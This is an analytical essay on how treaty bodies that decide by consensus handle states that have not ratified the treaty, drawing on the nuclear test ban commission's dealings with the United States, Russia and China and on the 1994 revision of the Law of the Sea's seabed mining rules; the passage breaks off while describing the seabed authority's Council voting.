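# Can a consensus body keep cooperating with a state that opposes the treaty it implements?

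## Consensus, ratification and the position of a state outside the treaty

Many international bodies that carry out treaties decide by consensus, meaning that a decision stands if no participant entitled to decide formally objects. This becomes awkward when an important state refuses to ratify the treaty and publicly rejects all or part of it, but still has a say in the body, because it may be able to block work it never agreed to. Some of these states attend for decades and let most decisions through, while others leave. The remaining members have to judge how much they would give up to keep an opposed state involved.

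The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would ban all nuclear test explosions, is a clear case. On 31 October 2025 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all UN members deal with disarmament, adopted a resolution supporting the treaty by 172 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The United States cast the only vote against. Its diplomats said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that it was not currently pursuing ratification and so could not support calls for it. On 10 November the commission that prepares for the treaty's entry into force met in Vienna, and the US delegation spoke on technical and financial issues, according to a Russian envoy in TASS's *US fails to clarify its position on nuclear tests*. The United States signed the treaty in 1996 but never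 ratified it, and signing is enough for a seat on the commission.

### How consensus differs from a vote

Under consensus, the chair presents a proposal, asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares it adopted without counting votes. People often confuse this with unanimity, which in the strict sense requires every member to vote yes, so a delegate who abstains or has no instructions from home blocks the decision. Some bodies disregard abstentions, and their unanimity then works much like consensus. Majority voting counts the votes on each side. The rules may require a larger majority, such as two thirds, or give members unequal votes, as the International Monetary Fund does according to their financial stakes.

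A hypothetical commission of five states has to decide whether to build a monitoring station. A and B want it. C has no view. D thinks it is too expensive but has more important disputes to deal with. E opposes the treaty that the station would serve. The chair asks for objections, nobody speaks, and the station goes ahead with the active support of only two states. It would have failed under strict unanimity because three states would not have voted yes. It would also have failed under majority voting, with A and B in favour, D and E against and C abstaining.

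If A, B, C and D all want the station and E objects, consensus fails, although a majority vote would have approved the station by four to one. Consensus is therefore a looser rule than majority voting when doubters stay quiet, but a much stricter one if any of them objects.

Early international organizations mostly required unanimity, because governments held that outvoting a state violated its sovereignty. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries turned to majority voting when unanimity proved impractical. Many bodies today take a middle course. Members must first try for consensus, and if they fail, the rules allow a vote, usually by qualified majority. If that vote requires a two-thirds majority, E's objection would delay the other four and cause some awkwardness, but it wouldn't stop them from getting their station.

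A delegation that lets a text pass without a vote does not necessarily agree with it, and can record its doubts in a statement before or after the decision. On the day of its test ban vote, the United States did this with a resolution against the dumping of radioactive waste, which passed without a vote despite substantive US concerns about the wording on radiological weapons. Russia went further on a resolution about a special session on disarmament by asking for a vote on one paragraph. The committee kept the paragraph by 156 votes to 1 and then adopted the whole resolution without a vote, according to the tables in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

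Of the 63 texts from the UN General Assembly's First Committee in 2025, 49 went to a recorded vote and 14 passed without one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). A state can register its objection in the committee but cannot block a text with majority support.

A conference that requires consensus cannot outvote an objector. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus. In October the General Assembly's First Committee noted that failure in a resolution led by Japan. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the resolution passed by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. The committee can pass resolutions over objections, but General Assembly resolutions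 on disarmament do not bind the states that are outvoted.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A government that signs a treaty accepts the negotiated text and signals that it may join. The state consents to the treaty's obligations later, when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in the national parliament. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules. Under Article 16, as reprinted by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), a state normally gives its consent when it deposits a formal instrument of ratification with the treaty's depositary, the office that keeps the official documents. It can also exchange instruments with the other states or notify them.

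A treaty's main obligations bind no state until the treaty enters into force, on conditions its negotiators set. The test ban treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. Nine of those ratifications were still missing at the end of August 2026, according to the list in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization, put the number of "parties" at 179. Strictly speaking, these are states that have ratified, because a treaty has no parties until it enters into force.

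The negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made the opposite choice. The treaty needed fifty ratifications, from any states, and is now in force. By October 2025 it had 95 signatories and 74 parties, according to the United Nations, and none of them has nuclear weapons. Requiring ratification by every indispensable state lets any one of them delay the treaty's entry into force, but if negotiators only count ratifications, the treaty may take effect without the states whose conduct it was meant to change.

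Voting for a treaty commits a state to far less than ratifying it. Of the nine states whose ratifications are missing, six voted for the resolution of October 2025: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Pakistan had not signed the treaty. India abstained, and the official list shows no vote by North Korea on the text as a whole. The United States therefore stood out more for its vote than for not having ratified the treaty, which was also true of the other eight states.

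Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory that has not yet ratified a treaty must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, calls this perhaps the most celebrated of the Convention's seven uses of that phrase. The duty is limited, since Article 18 does not require the signatory to pay, report or admit inspectors. Lawyers disagree about which acts would breach it, but for a treaty against nuclear tests, a nuclear test is the obvious candidate.

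James Lindsay blurs the distinction in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, where he writes that the treaty bars signatory countries from exploding nuclear devices. The ban proper will apply to parties, once there are any. Signatories owe only the interim duty. (The United States has also signed the Vienna Convention itself without ratifying it, though it accepts much of the Convention as customary law, the body of rules that bind states through general practice.)

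The interim duty in Article 18 lasts until a signatory has "made its intention clear not to become a party", which states usually do by letter to the depositary. The United States sent such a letter in May 2002 about the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000. In 2025 it said only that it was not "currently" pursuing ratification of the test ban treaty. That leaves open the possibility of ratifying later, so on a plain reading the duty still applies. A state that did renounce the treaty might also lose a seat it holds by signature, depending on the rules of the body concerned.

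Article 18 also covers states that have ratified a treaty not yet in force, but only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed". This condition does not apply to states that have only signed. After thirty years, a state that has ratified the test ban treaty could argue that the delay has released it from its obligation, but a signatory that wants to be released has to make clear that it does not intend to become a party.

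### Four positions for a state that has not ratified

The legal stages matter to a consensus body because they help determine who may object. A state that has not ratified the disputed treaty can have one of four relationships with the body that implements it.

| Position | Does it decide? | Does it pay? | What binds it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member by signature | Yes, alongside states that have ratified | Yes, an assessed contribution (its share under an agreed scale) | The interim duty of Article 18 and the body's own rules |
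| Member under an older or wider treaty | Yes in the wider body, but not on matters reserved for parties to the disputed agreement | Yes for the wider body, usually not for the disputed agreement | The older or wider treaty; Article 18 as well if it has signed the disputed one |
| Observer | No, though it can usually speak | Normally no assessed contribution, though it may volunteer money | None of the treaty's main obligations; Article 18 if it has signed |
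| Complete outsider | No | No | Only rules that bind it from elsewhere, such as customary law |

Membership by signature arises when states set up a preparatory body before their treaty is in force. It gives a state the most influence for the smallest legal commitment. In June, for instance, Iran addressed the test ban commission and expressed strong support for a treaty it has not ratified (Iran, 2026). This form of membership was presumably meant to be a brief stage before ratification, but it can last for decades when a treaty stalls.

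An opposed state has less standing in the other three positions. It can be a member under a wider treaty, as the United States was when it stayed out of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but belonged to the 1992 climate convention on which the protocol rests. It can be an observer, as the United States has long been at the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Or it can be a complete outsider, as North Korea is to the test ban treaty.

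States outside a treaty may still benefit from the work done under it. The test ban monitoring network, for example, also gives early warning of earthquakes and tsunamis. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, German delegates argued that the network benefits signatories and non-signatories alike. That is a good argument for funding the network, but it also suggests that a state loses little by staying outside the treaty.

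### Five measures of cooperation

A state's legal position does not reliably predict its behaviour. The United States is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and fully bound by it. Yet by October 2026 it had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for the year to the organization that implements the convention, according to an expert whom Reuters interviewed for The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Largely because of this, the organization was short of a quarter of its budget, and it planned to pause its operations in December.

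Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty but still contributes a good deal to it. Floyd told Chernenko in the Kommersant interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that 32 of the monitoring system's 337 facilities are on Russian territory, and that Russia runs them and sends their data to Vienna. Asking only whether a state "cooperates" would put these two cases in the wrong order. It is better to ask separately whether the state attends, pays, supplies data or services, refrains from blocking decisions, and follows the disputed rule.

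Attendance is the easiest sign of cooperation to observe, but also the weakest. The Russian envoy quoted in TASS complained that the Americans had accused Russia of secret tests without explaining their own plans. He was hostile to them and had no reason to invent their presence, so his account is decent evidence that they took part. It is not evidence that they came to help, since a delegation may attend to monitor its rivals.

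It is often unclear why a state has not paid its dues. The Trump administration has left many commitments to UN bodies unpaid, so its arrears to the chemical weapons organization are weak evidence of its view of chemical weapons. Selective funding is better evidence, because a state that funds only the parts of the work it accepts shows which parts it opposes.

Supplying data or services, such as running a station, lending experts or reporting national figures, can matter more than money. Other members can cover a missing payment if they are willing, but they cannot put a seismic station on the territory of a state that refuses to host one.

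Not blocking a decision counts as restraint only where a state's objection could have stopped it. The United States conceded little by staying silent on the radioactive waste text, because the First Committee could have adopted it by majority vote. The same silence would have been a real concession in a body that needs consensus. Restraint is also the hardest measure to judge from the record. If sponsors expect an objection and weaken their proposal beforehand, the meeting goes smoothly and the state looks cooperative in the minutes. Such dilution, the weakening of a rule or its enforcement to avoid an objection or keep a state from leaving, can be mistaken for restraint.

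The last measure is whether a state acts as the disputed rule would require even though it is not bound by it. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the test ban treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards, six of them by North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The United States had gone 33 years without a test when President Trump announced in late 2025 that testing would resume, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). At the end of August 2026, Floyd still described a resumption as a possibility. It is hard to tell how much of this long abstention is due to the treaty, since a state may refrain because it sees no need to test or because it expects others to follow.

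### Four views on keeping an opposed state in

People who want a state that opposes the treaty to keep cooperating disagree about how to achieve this. Some think members should separate technical work from the dispute, so that the state can take part in that work while the dispute remains unsettled. Others think members should change the treaty until the state can accept it. A third view is that willing members should make a further agreement, with its own decisions, that binds only those who join, while the opposed state keeps its place in the wider body. A fourth is that members should stop giving the state a veto, for example by allowing a vote when consensus fails, and accept the risk that it will leave.

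## The view that shared technical work can survive the dispute: the nuclear test ban commission

A government may want good data on other countries' underground explosions and still refuse to give up its own right to test. Some people would therefore let a state that opposes the treaty keep its seat and share in the technical work it finds useful, while governments debate ratification elsewhere. The test ban treaty's Preparatory Commission, known as the CTBTO after the organization it is preparing, has given this view an almost thirty-year trial by working with members that never ratified the treaty.

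The defenders mainly argue that the work couldn't wait, because a ban on nuclear tests needs some way of detecting them and a worldwide network of detectors takes decades to build. If the signatories had waited for the last ratification before starting, the treaty would have taken effect with nothing to check compliance. Mayhew and Höfter report in *Navigating the CTBTO* that some signatories also argue that neglecting the stations now would make entry into force far more expensive, and that the network already delivers valuable data. Floyd goes further in his foreword to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), crediting the treaty and its verification system with a powerful norm against testing. The practical argument doesn't depend on that claim, only on enough members wanting the data for their own reasons.

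### A seat for every signatory

The signatories set up the commission on 19 November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature. The CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) makes every signatory a member and divides the costs among all members on the UN scale of assessment, adjusted for differences between the UN's membership and the commission's. Ratification brings no extra rights in the commission, so Fiji, the first state to ratify, has one vote, the same as the United States.

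A state that has not signed the treaty can at most observe. The CTBTO's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) allow it to attend meetings at its own expense, without taking part in decisions, if the treaty assigns a monitoring station to its territory.

Members are supposed to take all decisions by consensus, but they can vote if that fails. When an issue comes up for a vote, the chair must postpone the vote for 24 hours, seek consensus in that time and report back. If there is still no consensus, questions of procedure are decided by a simple majority and questions of substance by a two-thirds majority. If members disagree about which kind a question is, it is treated as one of substance unless two thirds of them decide otherwise. Abstentions do not count as votes.

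If all 187 members vote, a substantive proposal needs 125 votes, so 63 opponents can stop it. If only the quorum of 94 attends, 32 opponents can stop it. A single objector can only delay it by a day.

The United States has no formal veto in the commission, although members aim for consensus at every level and an objection usually leads to more talks. Its leverage comes mostly from paying more than any other member and hosting stations that the others would struggle to replace. The other members could outvote it on the budget, but they would still need it to pay its share.

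Consensus caused trouble well before the US Senate voted on the treaty. More than 100 states came to the first session, in November 1996, to approve a four-month programme and up to $4 million to start it. They adjourned without deciding anything substantive and planned to resume the following March, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

The founding resolution also sets a penalty for arrears. A member that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the bill loses its vote until it pays, unless the commission accepts that the cause is beyond the member's control. The sanction is mild because the commission rarely votes. The penalty covers only the vote, so it is unclear whether a member that has lost its vote can still object to a consensus.

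The penalty became important in 2020, when the commission had to choose its next executive secretary and members disagreed over whether states in arrears could take part. If members cannot reach consensus on this appointment, they identify a leading candidate by secret ballot, who then needs the support of two thirds of them in a second vote. Floyd won the post in 2021 after a ballot. So the commission can vote when it has to, although this dispute was over who should lead it.

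Two working groups, both open to all members, prepare most decisions for the full commission. Working Group A handles budgets and administration in sessions of two or three days, attended mostly by diplomats based in Vienna. Working Group B handles verification in sessions of about ten days and draws technical experts from the members' capitals. A smaller Advisory Group of financial specialists, who serve in a personal capacity, reviews the budget before either group does.

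In 2025, for example, a group of waveform experts reviewed six presentations on NET-VISA, a program that uses machine learning to work out which signals from different stations belong to the same event. They recommended it as the starting point for the analysts' work, and Working Group B agreed. That year, 25 national data centres also gave feedback on analysis software that the American centre had supplied. A delegation that dislikes the treaty has little obvious reason to object to better software, and the case for separating technical work from the dispute rests on activities like these.

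Politics still enters the technical meetings. In August 2026 the European Union used a session of Working Group B to urge states to ratify "without any preconditions or further delay", according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). The signatories of 1996 asked the commission to follow the ratification process and to give information to states that requested it, and the commission now describes promoting signature and ratification as one of its two main activities. A state that opposes the treaty therefore helps to pay for a campaign against its own position, although about 80% of the budget goes to verification, according to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*.

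### The monitoring network and the inspections that must wait

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the stations, meaning they met its technical standards and counted as operational.

| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground | 50 | 45 |
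| Auxiliary seismic | Waves through the ground, as a supplement | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

Of the 28 stations not yet certified, eight were ready, two were under construction, five were under contract negotiation and 13 had not been started. The treaty assigns some stations to states that never signed it, so technical work alone can't complete the network.

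The different kinds of station complement each other. Seismic and sound waves give the time, place and size of an event, but a large chemical explosion can produce similar waves. Radioactive particles or gases such as xenon can show that the explosion was nuclear, if enough of them escape and the wind carries them to a detector.

All of this goes to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses it and sends both the raw data and its own bulletins to the signatories. Each government, not the centre, judges whether somebody has broken the ban. This probably helps to keep states that oppose the treaty in the commission, because the staff in Vienna never have to accuse a member.

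The commission deals with host states through facility agreements, which cover matters such as maintenance, taxes and customs. Customs terms matter because the secretariat handled 381 shipments in 2025, and a detector held at a border cannot be used for monitoring. A state can make such an agreement without ratifying the treaty, which gives the station a legal basis that does not depend on ratification. However, only 50 of the 89 host states had signed one by the end of 2025, and 42 of the agreements were in force. Many of the other states run their stations under less formal arrangements.

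On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, when a party will be able to request one wherever it suspects a nuclear explosion. Until then, the commission may only prepare by drafting a manual, training inspectors, and buying and testing equipment. It rehearsed large inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and planned a six-week exercise in Namibia for October and November 2026, as Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025) describes. The organization regards evidence from the ground as the final confirmation of a test, but until the treaty is in force, technical cooperation does not require a suspected state to open its territory to inspectors.

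Even the monitoring work is less separate from the dispute than it looks. Mayhew and Höfter describe an argument in Working Group A about how well to maintain the stations. Some signatories hold that the network exists only provisionally, so that the commission can test it, and that full maintenance should wait until the treaty enters into force. This position is legally consistent, but it would leave the equipment to age for as long as the treaty stays blocked.

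### The United States since the Senate vote

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 senators voting for it and 51 against, far short of the two thirds it needed. The United States did not withdraw its signature and so kept its seat. In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush told the commission that it would keep supporting the monitoring system but would neither pay for on-site inspections nor take part in work on them. It funded the commission selectively because it wanted the monitoring data but did not want to help build a system for inspecting a ban it opposed.

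The United States soon fell behind by much more than the money it was withholding for inspections. When it lost its vote in May 2007, it owed $38 million going back to 2002, The Washington Times (2007) reported. The American share was nearly a quarter of a budget of about $100 million, so the debt was roughly a year and a half of dues. Even if inspections took a tenth of the budget, which is about their share of the staff today, the money withheld for them would have come to only about $12 million over five years.

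Officials in Vienna warned that they could not complete the network without American money and that other countries might follow the American example. The United States later paid and regained its vote. Under President Obama it returned to the inspection work, and in 2009 it attended the conference on the treaty's entry into force for the first time in ten years. By the end of 2023 it had paid that year's dues in full, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Congress has meanwhile written limits into law that treat the monitoring system more generously than the rest of the commission's work, which partly preserves the distinction the Bush administration made.

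This episode is good evidence that technical work can be kept separate from a dispute over the treaty. The United States withheld money, lost its vote and later came back, without needing a new treaty or fresh admission, because it was still a signatory. The episode is weaker evidence that technical work persuades an opposed state to support the treaty, since the Senate has not voted on it again.

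American policy hardened in 2025. On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against the test ban resolution, explaining that several paragraphs were "inconsistent with U.S. policy or are undergoing policy review". It did not complain about the commission or the monitoring network. It also welcomed other countries' interest in verifying disarmament, although it voted the same day against a new group of experts on the subject because of the cost. Ten days later its delegates were in Vienna to discuss technical and financial matters. This conduct is consistent with a government that distinguishes between the treaty and the monitoring data, but also with one that has not finished its policy review.

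In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations, agencies and commissions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. At the end of August The Korea Times still listed the United States as a signatory of the test ban treaty, so it still had its seat on the commission.

### Russia and China

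Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. It remained a signatory, so it kept its seat, its vote and its duty to pay. The revocation changed very little in the commission's daily work.

In 2025 the commission trained Russian station operators at Dubna, near Moscow. It was also renewing Russian stations at Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino, and it made an urgent purchase for a fourth station that had failed or was at risk of failing. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) does not list Russia among the states that had paid their 2025 dues in full by 26 October, but Russia had paid by the end of December.

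Russia stayed away from the 2025 conference on the treaty's entry into force. Members hold these conferences every two years to press for the missing ratifications, and only states that have ratified take part in the decisions. Russia had revoked its ratification, so it would have had little influence there. It kept its seat in the commission, where it still has as much formal say as before. The technical work stayed separate from the dispute over the treaty partly because the two are handled in different meetings.

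China signed the treaty in 1996 and paid its dues in full for 2023, 2024 and 2025, but it has been slower to get its stations certified. The only station the commission certified in 2025 was a Chinese infrasound station, 29 years after China signed. That year the commission was also renewing Chinese seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou, and its staff or contractors visited two Chinese radionuclide stations for maintenance.

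Neither the United States nor China has used the dispute over ratification as a reason to leave the monitoring network. China can point to the missing American ratification to explain its own, and Russia, having withdrawn its ratification, can now do the same. Technical cooperation lets all three powers collect data on one another while each waits for another state to ratify first.

### Who had not paid

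The commission's income fell sharply in 2025. It assesses dues partly in dollars and partly in euros, and by the end of the year it had collected 84.3% of the dollar part, down from 95.4% a year earlier, and 83.5% of the euro part, down from 93.4%. If the dues matched the budget, about $13 million and €9.5 million were unpaid.

The United States was one of many states behind on their payments at the end of 2025. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that, as of 31 December 2025, 104 states had paid in full and 20 had paid in part, including Mexico, Peru, Uganda and the United States. The remaining 63 signatories appear on neither list, so they had apparently paid nothing towards that year's dues.

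The United States very likely owed most of the missing money. This is an inference from budget shares, because the lists don't include amounts and the commission has not published a breakdown. The American share of the budget is about 22%, and the other large contributors, including China, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia, had all paid in full. Mexico, probably the next largest of the partial payers, is assessed for little more than 1% of the UN's regular budget, so it would take a great many small debtors to leave a gap of almost 16%.

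The same reasoning suggests that the United States had paid most of its dues for 2024. Only 4.6% of the dollar contributions were unpaid at the end of that year, so even if the United States owed all of that amount, it had paid about four fifths of its share.

The partial payment for 2025 is weak evidence of the Trump administration's view of the commission. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) already listed the United States as a partial payer on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump took office. The administration also stopped paying towards the UN's regular budget, to which the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion by January 2026.

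Payments for 2026 looked worse by the middle of the year. On 21 June the CTBTO listed no payment from the United States and only partial payments from China and Russia. Two months later China was still not on the list of states that had paid in full. These are weak signs, since the United States often pays international bodies late and most of the large payers eventually pay. But the United States would lose its vote again, as it did in 2007, if any of its debt from 2025 stayed unpaid for 365 days after the bill.

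Members also froze the 2026 budget at its 2025 level of $139.3 million, with the euro part converted at the commission's own rate of one to one. The budget had usually risen in line with inflation and no further. Under the freeze, each percentage point of inflation reduces purchasing power by about $1.4 million.

So far the commission has absorbed the loss. Members could have claimed back a $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023, but they let the commission keep $12.4 million of it, mostly to keep the monitoring stations running. The secretariat grew from 312 to 325 staff in 2025 and worked on 62 station renewals. But the surplus was a one-time source of money, and the equipment is still aging. At the Working Group B session in August 2026, the EU was already warning about the effect of funding problems on the monitoring system.

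### The record on the five measures

The table compares the conduct of the three powers, mainly since 2023, when Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty. The other two have not ratified it.

| Measure | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends | Yes, including the November 2025 session | Yes, but missed the 2025 entry-into-force conference | Yes |
| Pays | In full for 2023; in part for 2025; nothing listed for 2026 by June | In full for 2023 and 2025; in part for 2026 by June | In full for 2023 to 2025; in part for 2026 by June |
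| Supplies data or services | Nine station renewals in 2025, as well as software | Three station renewals in 2025 | One new certification and two station renewals in 2025 |
| Refrains from blocking | No public sign of a blocked decision | No public sign of a blocked decision | No public sign of a blocked decision |
| Follows the ban | No declared test since 1992; threatened to resume in late 2025 | No declared test since the Soviet one of 1990; threatened to resume in late 2025 | No declared test since 1996 |

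Cooperation is strongest on data and services. Nine of the 62 station renewals that the commission completed or advanced in 2025 were at American facilities, from Alaska and Guam to Antarctica. Three of the nine were finished by the end of the year, including two on Wake Island in the Pacific. A country preparing to leave the network would have little reason to let this work go ahead, although long projects can also continue for a while simply because they are already under way.

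There is little evidence on blocking because the commission normally meets in private. Its calendar suggests some friction in 2025. The 63rd session had to resume in May, and the 64th, which began in June, did not finish until 7 November, three days before the next one opened. The published dates do not show what the difficulty was or who caused it. The budget freeze might be a form of dilution, if members settled on a figure they thought the largest payer would tolerate. It might equally reflect many governments' tight finances.

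The ban has held so far, but it is under more strain than the technical work. Besides threatening in late 2025 to resume testing, Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out secret tests, which both deny. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned at the end of August 2026 that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race. By then nobody had reported a new nuclear test explosion, but the United States had not withdrawn its threat or returned to supporting ratification.

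The monitoring network can only partly resolve such accusations. It was built to detect explosions of military significance and might miss a very small one in a well-prepared cavity. On-site inspections could be most useful for settling this kind of suspicion, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force. The accusing and accused states all belong to the commission, and each has helped prevent these inspections by not ratifying the treaty or by revoking its ratification.

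### Paying for a treaty the Senate rejected

Critics in the United States object that separating the technical work from the dispute over the treaty lets a government carry out much of an agreement that its legislature rejected. The Senate refused its consent in 1999, yet American taxpayers have kept paying for a commission whose purpose is to prepare for the treaty. The commission was supposed to be temporary, but it has lasted three decades and built most of what the treaty requires, even though the treaty is not in force.

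An article from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, also objects that the United States pays twice. The US Defense Department spends millions of dollars a year to run the American stations, and the United States also pays dues that support stations elsewhere. The article describes the United States as one of the few countries, perhaps the only one, to do both. It proposes that the United States pay only about 22% of the upkeep of its own stations and receive the rest from the commission in Vienna, and that it attach goals and clear measures of success to any further support.

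The complaint about double payment concerns how members share costs. Members could accept all or part of it without changing the treaty, which is an advantage of treating funding and ratification separately. However, part of the article's case rests on the claim that the United States has no duty to respect the treaty's object and purpose because it has not ratified it. That claim is doubtful because the United States has not renounced the treaty, so the interim duty of signatories probably still applies.

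The objection about the Senate is harder to answer, because it concerns who may commit the country. Defenders can reply that the senators voted on a ban and on inspections, and that paying for seismometers commits the United States to neither. The country still has no obligation to admit inspectors, which is the most intrusive part of the treaty. The reply is less convincing for the part of the budget that goes to promoting ratification.

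Defenders also point to the data the United States gets for a 22% share of the 2026 budget, about $31 million. The monitoring network supplies data continuously from 89 countries, including Russia and China, where the United States could hardly set up its own stations. American intelligence agencies have satellites and other means of detection, but their findings are secret and other governments have reason to distrust them. It is much harder for Russia or China to dismiss data that their own experts helped collect.

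This is a strong argument for staying in the network, but a weaker one for paying the full bill. Under the founding resolution, a debtor loses its vote but keeps its access to the data. The United States could therefore pay late or only in part and still receive the data for as long as the other members kept the stations running, as they have so far. The arrears of 2007, which the United States eventually paid, did not test how long the other members could do this with an ageing network and a frozen budget.

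## The view that the treaty should change to meet the objection: the seabed authority

The United States accepted most of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but rejected Part XI, which covers deep seabed mining. In 1994 the other states agreed to rewrite Part XI to meet most of the American objections. In Vienna, by contrast, the signatories of the test ban treaty worked around the missing ratifications without changing the treaty.

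Supporters of this approach argue that a country with ships, capital and mining companies can mine the seabed without joining a treaty, so rules it rejects may restrain only states that could not have mined anyway. If the country objects to only one part of the treaty, changing that part may harm the other states less than the country's absence would. Ratification also commits a state more firmly than shared technical work, which it can stop funding. The United Nations General Assembly reasoned similarly when it adopted the new text in July 1994, describing an agreement on Part XI as the best way to achieve universal participation.

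Changing the treaty to meet the objection is a gamble, because the other members must make concessions before they know whether the opponent will ratify. Even if they satisfy its president, ratification may still depend on a legislature that took no part in the negotiations.

### What the United States rejected

Part XI governs "the Area", the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, and makes it and its minerals the common heritage of mankind, which no state may claim. Most commercial interest is in polymetallic nodules, lumps on the ocean floor rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, especially those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. A company that wants to mine them needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica. Every party to the Convention is automatically a member of the Authority.

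President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign. His government accepted the Convention's rules on navigation and coastal waters, and in 1983 it said it would follow them. It objected to Part XI, which would have required mining companies to sell their technology to competitors, including the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority was to run. Part XI would also have required governments to help finance the Enterprise's first mine, and it set production ceilings to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The United States also feared that other states would outvote it in the Authority's Council. Years later, a review conference could have amended the system by a three-quarters majority and bound the states that had voted against the change, without the US Senate's consent.

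Other industrial countries had similar complaints. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, while France, Italy and Japan signed but delayed ratifying. In 1984 these five, together with Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States, agreed to respect the mining sites each of them licensed, which began a rival system. Developing countries supplied nearly all of the 60 ratifications that brought the Convention into force in November 1994. The Authority was about to open with few members that could pay for it or mine the seabed.

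### What the 1994 Agreement changed

Governments held informal talks from 1990 to 1994, as the Cold War ended and many turned towards market economics. The talks produced the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which kept the principle of common heritage and removed most of the machinery the United States disliked.

| Matter | Text of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
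|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | Miners had to offer their technology to the Enterprise and developing states if the open market did not supply it | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures; the Authority may ask miners and their governments to help |
| Production limits | A ceiling tied to growth in demand for nickel | No ceiling; ordinary trade rules on subsidies and discrimination apply |
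| Financing | Parties had to fund the Enterprise's first mine | Parties need not fund any mine; the Enterprise starts with joint ventures |
| Council seats | A seat for the largest consumer of the metals | A seat for the state with the largest economy in November 1994 |
| Council votes | Two thirds or three quarters, depending on the subject | Two thirds, unless a majority in any chamber objects |
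| Later amendments | A review conference could bind states that voted against | No such power; changes to Part XI need consensus in the Council |

The clause on the Council seat shows how closely the negotiators tailored the text to the United States. It reserves a place among the large consumers for the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force, if that state wants it. Because the date is fixed, the seat would stay American even if China's economy became larger. The Agreement also reduced miners' costs. It dropped the 1982 schedule of charges, which included a fixed fee of $1 million a year, and halved the application fee for exploration alone to $250,000.

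Amending the Convention by its own procedure would have taken years. The negotiators instead wrote a separate agreement that prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict. A state that ratifies the Convention today also accepts the agreement. States that had ratified earlier could sign under a simplified procedure, which bound them a year after the agreement's adoption unless they objected in writing.

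The Agreement needed 40 states to enter into force. At least seven had to come from a list of countries with early investments in seabed exploration, and five of those seven had to be developed. If too few of the listed countries had joined by November 1998, states would have had to end their provisional application of the new rules. These terms made the concessions depend on a group of industrial countries joining, but no single one of them could hold up the Agreement, whereas any of 44 states can hold up the test ban treaty. The Agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996 without the United States.

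### One decision in the Council

The Authority generally decides by consensus and votes only once members have exhausted all efforts to agree. In the Assembly, where every member sits, a question of substance then needs two thirds of the votes. The negotiators added a further voting requirement in the 36-member Council to reassure states with money at stake.

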